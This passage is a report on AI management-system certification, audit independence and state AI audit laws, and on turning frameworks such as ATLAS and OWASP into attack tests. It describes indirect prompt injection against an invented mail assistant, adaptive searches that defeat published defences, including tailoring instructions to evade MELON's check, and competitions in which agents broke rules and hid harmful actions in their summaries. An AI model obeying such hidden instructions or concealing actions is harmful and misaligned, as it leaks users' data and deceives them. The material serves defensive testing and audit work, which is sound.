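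### How a buyer checks a certificate

Tesseract Academy recommends that buyers ask for several things together:

1. The certificate number, which they need for any search of a register.
2. The names of the certification body and its accreditation body, and the date on which the certification body gained accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in particular. Accreditation for ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO 9001 does not carry over.
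3. The Statement of Applicability, or at least a list of the controls that the company excluded.

Buyers should also read the scope statement, because none of these answers helps if the certificate covers a different system.

Suppose a payment company asks for the retailer's certificate before connecting its service to the refund function. The retailer sends one dated March 2025. The certification body advertises its accreditation, but it was not accredited until December 2025, nine months after it issued the certificate. The certificate's scope is "AI-based product recommendations", and the Statement of Applicability excludes A.6.2.4 on the grounds that the software's supplier does the testing. The documents are authentic, but the payment company has learned almost nothing about the assistant from them.

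Public registers make these checks harder than they should be. IAF CertSearch, an international database of accredited certificates, does not let users list the certificates from a given certification body, so a buyer without a certificate number cannot browse for a supplier. Tesseract Academy, which sells such checks and benefits if they look difficult, searched more than 9,000 records in the UKAS register in August 2026. It found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001, nine months after BSI announced its accreditation. A failed search therefore does not show that a certification body is lying. The buyer can ask the certification body for its accreditation schedule, which lists the standards it may certify against. A buyer with one supplier to examine can do most of the work by email.

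### When one group sells advice, tests and certificates

The companies that certify AI management systems often belong to groups that sell other services to the same clients. A group paid to prepare a client for certification would have a reason to pass it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore bars a certification body, and every other part of the same legal entity, from offering management system consultancy, which includes writing a client's procedures or advising it on setting up the system. If a related company advised the client, the recognised safeguard is for the certification body to wait at least two years before certifying it. Individual auditors must also wait two years before auditing a client they have advised.

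How these rules apply to penetration testing is less clear. Testers who try to trick the retailer's assistant into paying a refund are not helping to build a management system. But Parsons also offers to match the findings to ISO clauses, add the results to the client's risk register and supply "implementation roadmaps". If LRQA's testers supplied entries for the retailer's risk register and its certification auditors then examined that register, the group would be checking some of its own work.

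Parsons presents the combination as an advantage because testers who understand the standard can produce evidence that an auditor can use. This is reasonable, but the article does not discuss impartiality or explain how the group separates the two teams. A client who wants to use one group for both should ask which legal entity will sign each contract, who will write the risk register and whether the auditors will assess their colleagues' tests. Hiring a tester from an unrelated firm avoids most of the impartiality problem.

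Even a certification body that sells only certification depends on fees from the companies it audits, and a dissatisfied client can move to a more lenient competitor. Accreditation is supposed to limit this pressure, but the accreditation body can observe only a small share of audits.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for compliance audits. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of its clients alleged in the post *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) that the company generated auditors' conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms then signed reports they had not properly checked. According to the post, clients could also accept ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place.

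deepdelver concentrates on SOC 2, in which an accountancy firm reports on a service company's security and related controls. The allegations are therefore not evidence about ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. They are relevant because companies also use software and templates to prepare for ISO audits, and an auditor who accepted the output without checking would defeat the purpose of either.

In the post, deepdelver claims that Delve's website listed a penetration test for the writer's company, which had only had a vulnerability scan. The writer also describes negotiating a price of $6,000 for SOC 2, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the testers had received all the money, they would have earned only $30 an hour. A customer shown either kind of claim should ask for the test report, with the testers' names and the dates they worked.

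Delve disputes the allegations. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, writes that someone bought the service under false pretences, stole internal data and used it in a smear campaign. The reply says the posts mix fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. It also apologises to customers and admits that the company fell short of its own standards as it grew. Delve says it has removed audit firms that did not meet its standards, halted any automation that interacts with audits, offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests, and made clear on its platform that the templates are only starting points. These steps do not settle whether the allegations are true, because a company might sensibly take them either way.

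Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that clients including Lovable and Wispr Flow announced they were moving to competitors, and that Delve attributed the similarities between its reports to standard industry templates. Templates are common, and two honest reports may share a lot of wording. Asking the auditor which records they sampled, whom they interviewed and what they found wrong would be more informative than comparing the wording of reports.

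### New rules for AI auditors

California and Illinois have passed laws that regulate some AI audits, but these are unlikely to affect the retailer's certificate soon. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two Californian bills together. SB 813 covers how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors.

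From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The law's text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of internal controls, processes or systems that are "necessary for compliance with state law". A voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 audit seems to fall outside the definition, as does a penetration test that the retailer bought for its own purposes. That could change if the retailer used the audit to show compliance with a California law.

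The independence rules do more than ban consultancy. Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work, and the law's examples include any "assessment" that they materially designed or carried out for the client. A firm that had tested the retailer's assistant could therefore have trouble auditing whether that test was adequate. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, and a firm may not assign anyone to the audit who, as the client's employee in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for its subject. A reasonable fee is not in itself a conflict. Licensed accountants can generally meet these requirements by following their own profession's rules.

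AB 1405 also requires auditors to describe the limitations of each audit, including anything within scope that they did not assess and any important gaps in their evidence or access. Clients elsewhere could already put the same requirement in a contract. Registered auditors will have to display their registration number in advertisements, and some buyers may mistake it for a mark of quality. The state's website must therefore carry a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

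Illinois's SB 315 applies to developers of the most advanced AI models. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its independent audit requirement follows a year later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois largely modelled its law on those in California and New York, which do not require independent audits.

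Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028, or within 90 days of coming under the requirement. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the auditor must have expertise in the safety of such models and no financial conflicts. The auditor evaluates whether the developer substantially complies with the Act and assesses its internal controls. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted report.

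Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Outsiders will get more than a certificate because they can read part of the report. But Greenberg Traurig describes the auditor's task as examining compliance and controls. That could include checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised, which is different from attacking the model.

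### Why the audit is still worth having

Even an excellent penetration test achieves little if nobody acts on the report. Suppose testers show that a sentence hidden in an email makes the retailer's assistant pay a false refund. They send their findings to the security team, which cannot change the assistant. The customer service team could change it but never receives the report, so the flaw is still there six months later.

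An AI management system is meant to prevent this by requiring the retailer to assign responsibility, correct nonconformities and review whether the corrections worked. Manimbo and Sigman recommend a single accountable owner for AI governance, even if several departments do the work. An auditor returning for the surveillance audit can ask that person what happened to the finding, whereas the testers' contract may have ended when they delivered the report.

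The audit also pushes the organisation to list its AI systems, because it can hardly choose a scope or assess its risks without doing so. Parsons begins a penetration test with a similar search and claims that many organisations do not know all the AI systems they run. If the retailer's marketing department had connected its own chatbot to the order database, a red team hired to attack the support assistant might never hear of it. With a list, the retailer could still leave the chatbot out of the certificate's scope, but it would do so knowingly.

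This case for the audit comes largely from firms that sell audits or tests, and neither Schellman article compares how quickly certified and uncertified companies fix their flaws. The reasoning is still plausible, and a customer can check it for a single supplier by picking one serious finding from last year's security test and asking to see its entry in the risk register, the name of the person who had to fix it and the result of the retest.

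## Turning clauses into a scope and test cases

A customer can trace a serious finding through a supplier's risk register only if someone has attacked the system and produced one. Neither the AI RMF nor ISO/IEC 42001 contains the attacks, so a consultancy that sells a "framework-aligned" test has to work out how its attacks relate to the framework. It can start from the client's risks and controls and choose attacks that would show whether the controls work, or it can attack the system as it would for any other client and add clause numbers to the findings afterwards. Both reports could have the same title, but a client can find out which it is buying by asking for the test plan before the work starts and checking whether it already includes the clause numbers.

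### What the consultancies publish

Public descriptions of these services vary a good deal in how closely they tie tests to a framework. Parsons, writing for LRQA, names clauses. Schellman's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024) offers questions for deciding what to test. NCC Group lists a range of separate services, as does *AI Security Services* by Bureau Veritas, a testing and certification group. Most of these services take their attack techniques from MITRE ATLAS or OWASP lists, which are public catalogues of attacks and weaknesses.

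| Firm | What it connects to a framework | Clauses named | Source of attack techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRQA, as Parsons describes it | Tests of particular risk treatments, and a report that matches findings to clauses | ISO/IEC 42001 clauses 6, 8 and 9, and impact assessments under Annex A | MITRE ATLAS, OWASP guidelines and current threat intelligence |
| Schellman | The test as a whole, as a companion to certification | None | Published guidance, including OWASP's guide to testing web applications |
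| NCC Group | A readiness review, separate from its red teaming | None | OWASP's lists for machine learning and language models |
| Bureau Veritas | A compliance assessment, separate from its penetration tests | None | OWASP's list for language models, and STRIDE, a general method for finding threats to software |

Parsons links clause 6 to whether risk treatments work, clause 8 to the need to retest as a model changes, and clause 9 to measuring results over time. These links are reasonable but incomplete. Clause 6 mainly covers planning, and the duty to verify that a treatment works is in 8.3, so if a report filed its results only under clause 6, an auditor would not have enough evidence for 8.3. The article doesn't mention control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, and gives no example of a clause turned into a test. A prospective client could ask LRQA for one.

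Schellman's questions are more useful for planning an attack, although they contain no clause numbers. Several concern where the model comes from. If the client reaches a model through an established provider's API, the provider secures its own servers, so the testers can concentrate on the client's access keys, its logging and what its application does with the model's answers. If the client trained or fine-tuned a model, the testers should also examine the training data and try to make the model leak it. Another question is what the worst outcome could be. For the retailer's support assistant, this would probably be a stream of false refunds, which the testers could then try to cause.

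For agents, *How a Penetration Test Builds Customer Trust & Strengthens ISO 42001 Certification* (Tomkiel, 2026) describes how Schellman's testers examine servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting a model to outside tools. They inspect the opening exchange between the agent and the server to learn which tools the server offers. The resulting list can reveal functions that the client's documents omit. They also check whether stolen access tokens work elsewhere and whether breaking into one tool gives access to the others.

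Tomkiel also claims that certification shows a company has processes and that penetration testing proves they work. The second claim goes too far. A test can show that a filter stopped certain attacks on a certain day, but the filter might have worked because of a recent change by the model's provider, with no contribution from the company's risk process.

NCC Group and Bureau Veritas keep the two kinds of work separate, at least on their public pages. This helps because readers are less likely to mistake a red-team report for proof of compliance if it has no clause numbers. However, the client then has to add the findings to its own risk register.

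### The catalogues that connect a risk to an attack

ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works mainly for the US government. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* defines a tactic as the attacker's goal at one stage, such as getting data out, and a technique as a method of reaching that goal, such as prompt injection. Sub-techniques describe variations. ATLAS also contains mitigations and case studies of attacks. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends the catalogue for threat modelling because, in the firm's experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

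ATLAS changes quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counts 66 techniques in the September 2025 version, and Vectra AI counts 84 in the November version. A test plan that covered every technique in September would have covered at most 79% of the November list. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. A report that claims "full ATLAS coverage" should therefore give the version.

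Some of the catalogue's growth reflects who contributes to it. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, worked with MITRE to adapt techniques from its own matrix of attacks on agents. Vendors are a sensible source because they see many attacks, but the catalogue will be fuller in the areas that contributors study. Users can now filter techniques by maturity, the strength of the evidence that they work. A "feasible" rating means that someone has made the technique work in a research or academic setting. A tester with little time might leave out techniques with this rating, but could then miss an attack that criminals soon adopt.

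OWASP is a non-profit foundation best known for its list of common weaknesses in web applications. The 2025 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications starts with prompt injection and includes excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which starts with hijacking an agent's goal and also covers misuse of the agent's tools and privileges. A language-model test that uses only the older list can easily miss what an agent might do with its tools. The edition matters here too, because Parsons cites OWASP's list for model evasion and model extraction, and neither has its own entry in the 2025 edition.

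These catalogues contain names and descriptions, so a tester still has to write the test and decide what counts as passing. The *MITRE / ATLAS* page from LatticeFlow AI, an AI evaluation company, has a section for pass-or-fail evaluations, but the company has not yet defined any. MITRE has started on the tests. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts MITRE plans to release that imitate attackers, beginning with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

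### SAFE-AI and its interview questions

*SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), connects the attacks to security controls. It identifies 100 controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue that AI affects. For each threat, it lists the relevant controls under four parts of a system (the environment, the AI platform, the models and the data), describes the risk that would remain and gives an ATLAS identifier. An assessor who already uses SP 800-53 can therefore look up a threat and see which controls to examine.

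For indirect prompt injection, the report lists six controls, all for the platform, including least privilege, monitoring and input checking. Kressel and colleagues warn that these offer limited protection, because an injected prompt can come from any data source that the organisation does not control. They list CA-8, the penetration testing control, for four other threats, including backdoors and zero-day exploits, but not for this one. Someone who looked up only prompt injection could therefore gather evidence of permissions and monitoring without ever trying an injection. The security row of the crosswalk that NIST hosts has much the same fault.

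SAFE-AI also provides interview questions with model answers. For CA-8, the assessor asks how often the organisation carries out penetration tests and what they cover. The model answer is a sentence with blanks for the frequency and scope, so an organisation could complete it with an annual test of the login page. The questions on least privilege are more probing. In one, the assessor asks what permissions each plugin has and how the organisation keeps them from becoming excessive. A tester can then use the answer to try to exceed those permissions.

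Kressel and colleagues published the report in April 2025, before most of the agent techniques were added to ATLAS. The report's entries on plugins and excessive agency are still relevant, but anyone assessing an agent should check them against a recent version of ATLAS.

### An invented example: the mail assistant

In this invented example, a company's staff use an AI assistant that can read their email and the company's shared documents, and can send mail from their addresses to anyone inside or outside the company. When an employee asks it to summarise the morning's messages and answer the routine ones, the assistant fetches the messages, looks up documents that seem relevant, and writes and sends the replies. The company's workplace team wrote the software, which uses an outside provider's language model through an API.

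The company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for "the development and operation of the staff mail assistant by the workplace team". The certificate covers the team's procedures, its software, the standing instructions it gives the model and a filter for suspicious text. The attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could use to influence the assistant or do harm through it, is considerably larger than this scope.

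The provider's model is only partly inside the boundary. The auditor can examine the contract and how the team chose the provider, but nobody at the company can inspect the model, and the provider may replace it with a new version. The document store is outside because another department runs it. Contractors can upload files there, and the assistant reads them just as it reads the staff handbook. The mail administrators, who are also outside the boundary, gave the assistant permission to send to any address when the team installed it, and no one has reconsidered that permission since. Anyone who knows an employee's address can send mail to the inbox.

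Suppose an outside attacker sends an employee an email containing an instruction, in invisible text, to find the latest salary file and send it to a certain address. When the employee asks the assistant to summarize the day's mail, the assistant reads the instruction, takes the file from the document store and sends it out. The attacker has used an open inbox, another company's model, another department's documents and a permission that the mail administrators granted. The workplace team's software mostly passed the text along, and its filter failed to stop it.

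A tester who stays within the certified boundary might use a test account to type hostile requests into the assistant's window and find that it refuses them all. That result would be accurate but would have very little to do with this attack.

### From the clause to the evidence

To test the filter properly, the company has to go from the clause to a risk, then to an attack technique, a test case, a pass criterion and evidence, and it can lose something important at each step.

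The relevant clause is 8.3, on verifying risk treatments. The risk register then has to include the filter's purpose. "An outsider uses an email to make the assistant send out confidential files" is specific enough to test. If the entry is just "data leakage", the team may check whether employees paste customers' details into the assistant and forget about outsiders.

The technique is prompt injection, AML.T0051 in ATLAS. Kressel and colleagues use that identifier for both direct and indirect prompt injection, so a report that marks AML.T0051 as tested might cover only requests that a tester typed in. ATLAS has separate sub-techniques for the two, and the report should cite the one the testers used.

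The test case specifies where in the email the instruction sits, how it is worded, what the employee asks for, which file the attacker wants and where the file should go. Generic attack prompts are a poor substitute. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) argue in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that a banking chatbot's attack success rate, for example, can mislead if the prompts have nothing to do with banking. Likewise, the mail assistant might refuse many requests for bomb-making instructions and still forward the salary file.

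A pass criterion should be based on what the assistant did. The assistant might send the file and then reply with a good summary or even a refusal, so testers should check the outgoing mail log. They should also give it some ordinary work, because an assistant that refused to open any mail would pass a test that only counted leaks. The company has to set the criterion before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could describe three leaked files in a hundred attempts as a "97% block rate" and count that as a pass.

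The evidence should let somebody else check the result, so it should include the hostile emails, the mail log, the permissions in force, and the versions of the model, filter and standing instructions. Without the model's version, nobody can tell next year whether the result applies to the assistant that staff are using. Srivastava and colleagues point out that an attack success rate applies to a particular session and may not be reproducible, which makes the raw records more valuable than the percentage. MEASURE 2.1 in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) also calls for documenting the test sets, metrics and tools.

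The company could draw up the following plan. The clauses and subcategories do not require these particular tests, and the company would choose the criteria itself.

| Requirement | Risk | Attack or weakness | Test case | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 8.3, verifying risk treatments | An outsider obtains confidential files | Indirect prompt injection by email | A tester hides an instruction to send out a marked file, and an employee asks for a summary of the mail | The mail log shows that no marked file left in any planned attempt |
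| A.6.2.4, verification and validation | A contractor diverts customers' payments | Indirect prompt injection through a shared document | A contractor's account uploads a false bank account number with an instruction to use it, and an employee asks for replies to invoice queries | No draft or sent reply contains the false number |
| MEASURE 2.7, security and resilience | The assistant sends outside mail that nobody approved | Excessive agency | A tester uses the assistant's own access to send messages to outside addresses | The mail server holds each message until an employee approves it |
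| MEASURE 2.10, privacy | Staff read files that they have no right to open | Weak access control | A junior employee's account asks about a restricted folder | No answer contains the marker text planted in the folder |
| A.10.3, suppliers | A new version of the provider's model follows hidden instructions more readily | Indirect prompt injection by email or document | The team repeats the email and document tests before switching to the new version | The new version meets the same criteria as the old one |
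| MEASURE 2.4, monitoring in production | An attack succeeds and nobody notices | Indirect prompt injection | Testers make the assistant send out a harmless marked file, with only the security manager informed | Staff open an incident within an hour |

The assistant would fail the excessive agency test today because it can send mail anywhere without approval. The company could discover this just by reading the mail server's settings. Once the administrators add the approval rule, testing the rule will be easier to interpret than testing the model, because the server applies the same rule however persuasive the hidden text is. An employee could still approve a bad message without reading it, so the email test stays in the plan.

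### Promptfoo's ready-made mapping

Some assessors will prefer a tool that already maps the framework to tests. Promptfoo, a tool for testing language-model applications, has a public mapping. In its *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* guide, a user selects a MEASURE subcategory and the tool generates attack prompts for it, sometimes rewording them as jailbreaks. The mapping includes tests for 20 of the 22 MEASURE subcategories. It omits MEASURE 1.3, on involving independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system, and MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact.

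The number 20 looks much less impressive beside the outcomes that the subcategories describe.

| Subcategory | Outcome | Tests in Promptfoo | What the prompts can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.1 | The organisation documents its test sets, metrics and tools | Attempts to extract personal data | Nothing about the documentation, though the records of the run could be part of it |
| MEASURE 2.4 | The organisation monitors the system in production | Attempts to cause unauthorised actions and misinformation | Whether the system misbehaves, but not whether anyone is watching |
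| MEASURE 2.7 | The organisation evaluates and documents security and resilience | Requests for help with cybercrime, and attempts at shell and SQL injection | Some of the system's security weaknesses |
| MEASURE 2.8 | The organisation examines risks to transparency and accountability | Attempts to get past access controls | Security weaknesses, under a subcategory about something else |
| MEASURE 2.10 | The organisation examines privacy risk | Attempts to extract personal data | Whether these prompts make the system reveal such data |
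| MEASURE 3.3 | Users and others can report problems | Attempts to cause unauthorised actions and misinformation | Nothing about how people report problems |

Promptfoo's paraphrasing of NIST's outcomes is part of the problem. Promptfoo describes MEASURE 2.8 as covering privacy and data protection, but in NIST's text it covers transparency and accountability. Promptfoo's wording of MEASURE 2.4, 2.6, 2.9 and 2.13 also differs from NIST's. A firm that copied Promptfoo's labels into its report would match sound test results to outcomes that NIST did not write.

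Prompts cannot test what an organisation's staff do, so they cannot cover the choice and review of measurement methods (MEASURE 1.1 to 1.3), the documentation of tests (2.1), the treatment of human subjects (2.2), environmental impact (2.12), the evaluation of the measurement process itself (2.13) or the tracking of risks (3.1 to 3.3). Testing the monitoring under 2.4 requires both an attack and someone to check the alarm. Promptfoo acknowledges that MEASURE 2.12, 3.3 and 4.3 need other processes, but its mapping still attaches prompts to 3.3 and 4.3. Elsewhere in the guide, Promptfoo claims that a full run "tests your AI system against all NIST AI RMF measurement criteria".

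A single test can also count toward many subcategories. Promptfoo maps its excessive agency test, which checks whether a system takes actions it should not, to 13 subcategories, but not to MEASURE 2.7. If the invented company ran only the MEASURE 2.7 set on its mail assistant, it would try requests for help with crimes and attempts to run operating-system or database commands, but it would not put a hidden instruction in an email or a document. The assistant could pass all of these tests and still send the salary file outside the company.

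This mapping alone isn't a fair basis for judging the whole tool, because Promptfoo's guide also shows how to add tests from OWASP's list to the same run and advises users to combine automated tests with manual review. Because the mapping is published, a buyer can find its faults in an afternoon, which most consultancies don't allow. Anyone offered a "NIST-aligned" automated scan should ask for the equivalent list and read the MEASURE 2.7 row first.

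### Scoping from the framework or from a threat model

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want and how they could get it. Someone modelling threats to the mail assistant would ask who can write something the assistant reads and what the assistant can do afterwards. These questions lead quickly to the inbox, the document store and the mail permissions, none of which appears in the certificate's scope.

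MITRE (2026) worked in this direction when it investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The investigators matched attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques, drew the sequence of steps and looked for chokepoints, meaning techniques that attackers rely on. Sending mail to an outside address is a chokepoint for anyone who wants the mail assistant to email files out of the company, because the file has to pass the mail server however the hidden instruction is worded.

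A scope drawn from the AI RMF can cover the same areas if the assessor starts with the Map function, as NIST expects most users to do. MAP 4 covers risks from every component, including third-party software and data, and for MAP 5.1 NIST suggests consulting public incident reports. NIST also cautions that the framework's actions are not a checklist. An assessor who goes straight to MEASURE 2.7 could miss the document store if nobody at the company had listed it as a concern.

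Threat models have gaps too. They usually cover a system that somebody has already identified, so the inventory of AI systems under GOVERN 1.6 is more likely to reveal a second assistant in another department. A threat model that considers only attackers will also miss accidents, such as the mail assistant confusing two clients with the same surname and sending one of them the other's contract. Kressel and colleagues note that unintended threats can have consequences similar to those of attacks. The quality of a threat model also depends on its author's imagination, which is a good reason to compare it with recent versions of ATLAS and the OWASP lists.

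For an attack test, the threat model is a better starting point than the framework because it covers the attacker's path across departments and suppliers. The assessor can then check the framework for systems, accidents and duties that the threat model left out. The contract should list every component the testers will not touch and give the reason. For instance, it should list the provider's servers, because the company has no authority to let anyone attack them. The testers can still test the AI model's behaviour inside the assistant if the provider's terms allow it.

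In SAFE-AI, Kressel and colleagues treat security controls for an outside AI service as "hybrid". The provider carries out part of each control, the customer carries out the rest, and the customer has to establish exactly where the division lies. The provider might be responsible for protecting the model from theft, while the customer decides what the assistant may read and where it may send mail. If the contract leaves a control unassigned, the testers should assume nobody is carrying it out and include it in the test.

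## Attacking the system: fixed suites and adaptive testers

The company with the mail assistant now has six test cases, each with a pass criterion, but its plan does not specify how hard the testers should try. The first case uses an email with a hidden instruction to send out a marked file. One team might copy fifty such emails from a public collection, send them in an evening and report that no file got out. Another might send the same fifty, study the assistant's responses and spend a week rewriting the emails until one worked. Both teams would have followed the plan, and an auditor looking for evidence under clause 8.3 might accept either report.

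### Three ways of running the same test

The cheapest way to attack the system is with a fixed test suite. Someone writes the attacks in advance, the tester sends them unchanged, and a program checks what the system did. A well-known example is AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich developed to test agents in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent comes across data containing an instruction to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction.

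A team can rerun a fixed suite whenever it changes the model or the filter, and see by the next morning whether an old attack has started working again. It can also compare two products by running the same attacks on both. But developers can read a public suite too, and may train a model or tune a filter to stop those particular attacks. A good score is then only weak evidence that the product would stop other attacks.

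Automated search takes more resources because a program has to write new attacks for each system. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as a loop. The program proposes attacks, sends them to the system, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the most promising to write the next batch. A second language model often writes the attacks, using the target's responses. Some versions also train that model on its successes, and others calculate changes to the attack from the target's internal parameters, which a tester can rarely see in a commercial product.

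The tester needs perhaps several hundred queries per scenario, and an engineer to connect the search to the system and write the scoring rule. A bad rule can waste the whole effort. In one trial, Nasr and colleagues' attacking model began repeating a phrase many times, which scored well because language models tend to echo repeated text. This revealed almost nothing about the defence, so somebody has to read the high-scoring attacks before reporting them.

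Skilled human testers are the most expensive option. They can read the product's documentation, guess what its developers overlooked, combine a hidden instruction with a carelessly granted permission, and notice failures that no scoring rule covers. Their results depend on who they are, how long they work and what they know about the defences, so a second team could easily find different problems.

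| Method | Cost | Repeatability | Failures it finds best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | Low: mostly computing time | High, although a model's answers vary between runs | Known attacks that still work or have started working again |
| Automated search | Moderate: hundreds of queries per scenario, and an engineer's time | Moderate: a tester can reuse the settings and replay saved attacks, but a new search may find different ones | New wordings that get past a particular model or filter |
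| Skilled people | High: days or weeks of expert time, or prize money | Low: another team may take another route | Combinations of weaknesses, and failures that nobody planned to look for |

### How much adaptation adds

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared old and new attacks on a single model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgraded model resisted AgentDojo's standard attacks much better than its predecessor.

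CAISI's staff worked with red-teamers from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They developed new attacks on a random selection of the user tasks in the workspace setting, then tried them on tasks they had held back, to check that the attacks didn't work only on the examples used to develop them. The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target's environment.

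A vendor that had run only the standard suite could truthfully have reported that its agent resisted the suite's best attack 89% of the time. The agent was the same in both measurements. Still, 81% is the success rate of the best new attack on one model from 2024, not an estimate of how often an ordinary criminal would succeed.

CAISI's staff also spent several days fixing bugs and making other improvements to the suite, and added three kinds of malicious task: running a program from an untrusted address, copying large amounts of a user's data and sending personalised phishing emails. They frequently got the agent to do all three. An average success rate for any such suite can hide large differences in how harmful the tasks are. Five of the tasks had an average success rate of 57% (80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times), but they included both sending a harmless email and running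 a malicious script.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked the same question about defences. They attacked twelve published defences, each with a method they expected to work against it. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Under the new attacks, the rate rose above 90% for most of the twelve. The defences covered both jailbreaks and prompt injection. The results below are for prompt injection on a selection of AgentDojo scenarios, with one example of each kind of defence. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario, and the last column covers only the scenarios in which it succeeded.

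| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Automated search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Marks which text the model should trust | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign, a modified Llama model | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| PIGuard, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filters out suspicious text | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 20 |

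The medians are low enough for a consultancy to run this kind of search for most clients. The results for a smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, show how a fixed attack can make a defence look better than it is. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios when the model had no defence. A supplier could have tested any of these filters on that model with the fixed attack and credited the filter with a perfect score that the model would also have achieved without it.

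The MELON defence is easier to defeat when the attacker knows how it works. MELON runs the agent twice, and on the second run it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the material. When the attacking model knew nothing about how MELON works, the search succeeded 76% of the time against a Llama model with this defence. Given a full description, the attacking model soon wrote instructions that applied only during the first run, and success rose to 95%. Testers without the defence's documentation may therefore overestimate how well it would resist a well-informed attacker.

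These percentages are not comparable across defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested them with different attacks and benchmarks. They also left out defences in which the agent plans all its steps before it reads any untrusted material. In most of their scenarios, attacks on such an agent would have been certain to fail, because a hidden instruction would arrive too late to change the plan. But an agent that works this way can do fewer jobs. The mail assistant could summarise messages, but would struggle to answer one without letting its contents influence what it does next. The evidence is therefore strong against defences that rely on a model or filter to recognise malicious text, and much weaker against restrictions on what the agent can do.

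Some of the filters also made the agent less useful. Running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed 74% of its ordinary tasks with no defence and 39% with PIGuard.

### What people find

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Both people and the automated search attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A client who pays for "expert red teaming" should therefore ask who will do the work, because one person with a good reputation in the field may be worth more than a larger team without one.

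The largest experiment of this kind, sponsored by UK AISI and several AI developers, took place in March and April 2025 on a platform run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their own rules, competing for a share of $171,800 in prizes. The organisers built 44 scenarios with simulated tools and hid the names of the 22 models. An automated judge assessed each submission, and participants could appeal to human experts.

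The attacks succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model broke its rules in every kind of scenario. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions on average, and indirect ones in 27.1%. The mail assistant faces both kinds, so a tester who only types hostile requests into its window would miss the kind that succeeded far more often.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks for a new benchmark. Most models broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 queries from it. In effect, the skilled people had written a fixed suite that was very good while it was new. The organisers planned to keep the leaderboard private and update it through further competitions to stop developers from simply preparing for the attacks.

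A follow-up, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), looked at attacks that the user would not notice. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. For example, the agent might mark an urgent email as read and leave it out of an otherwise good summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

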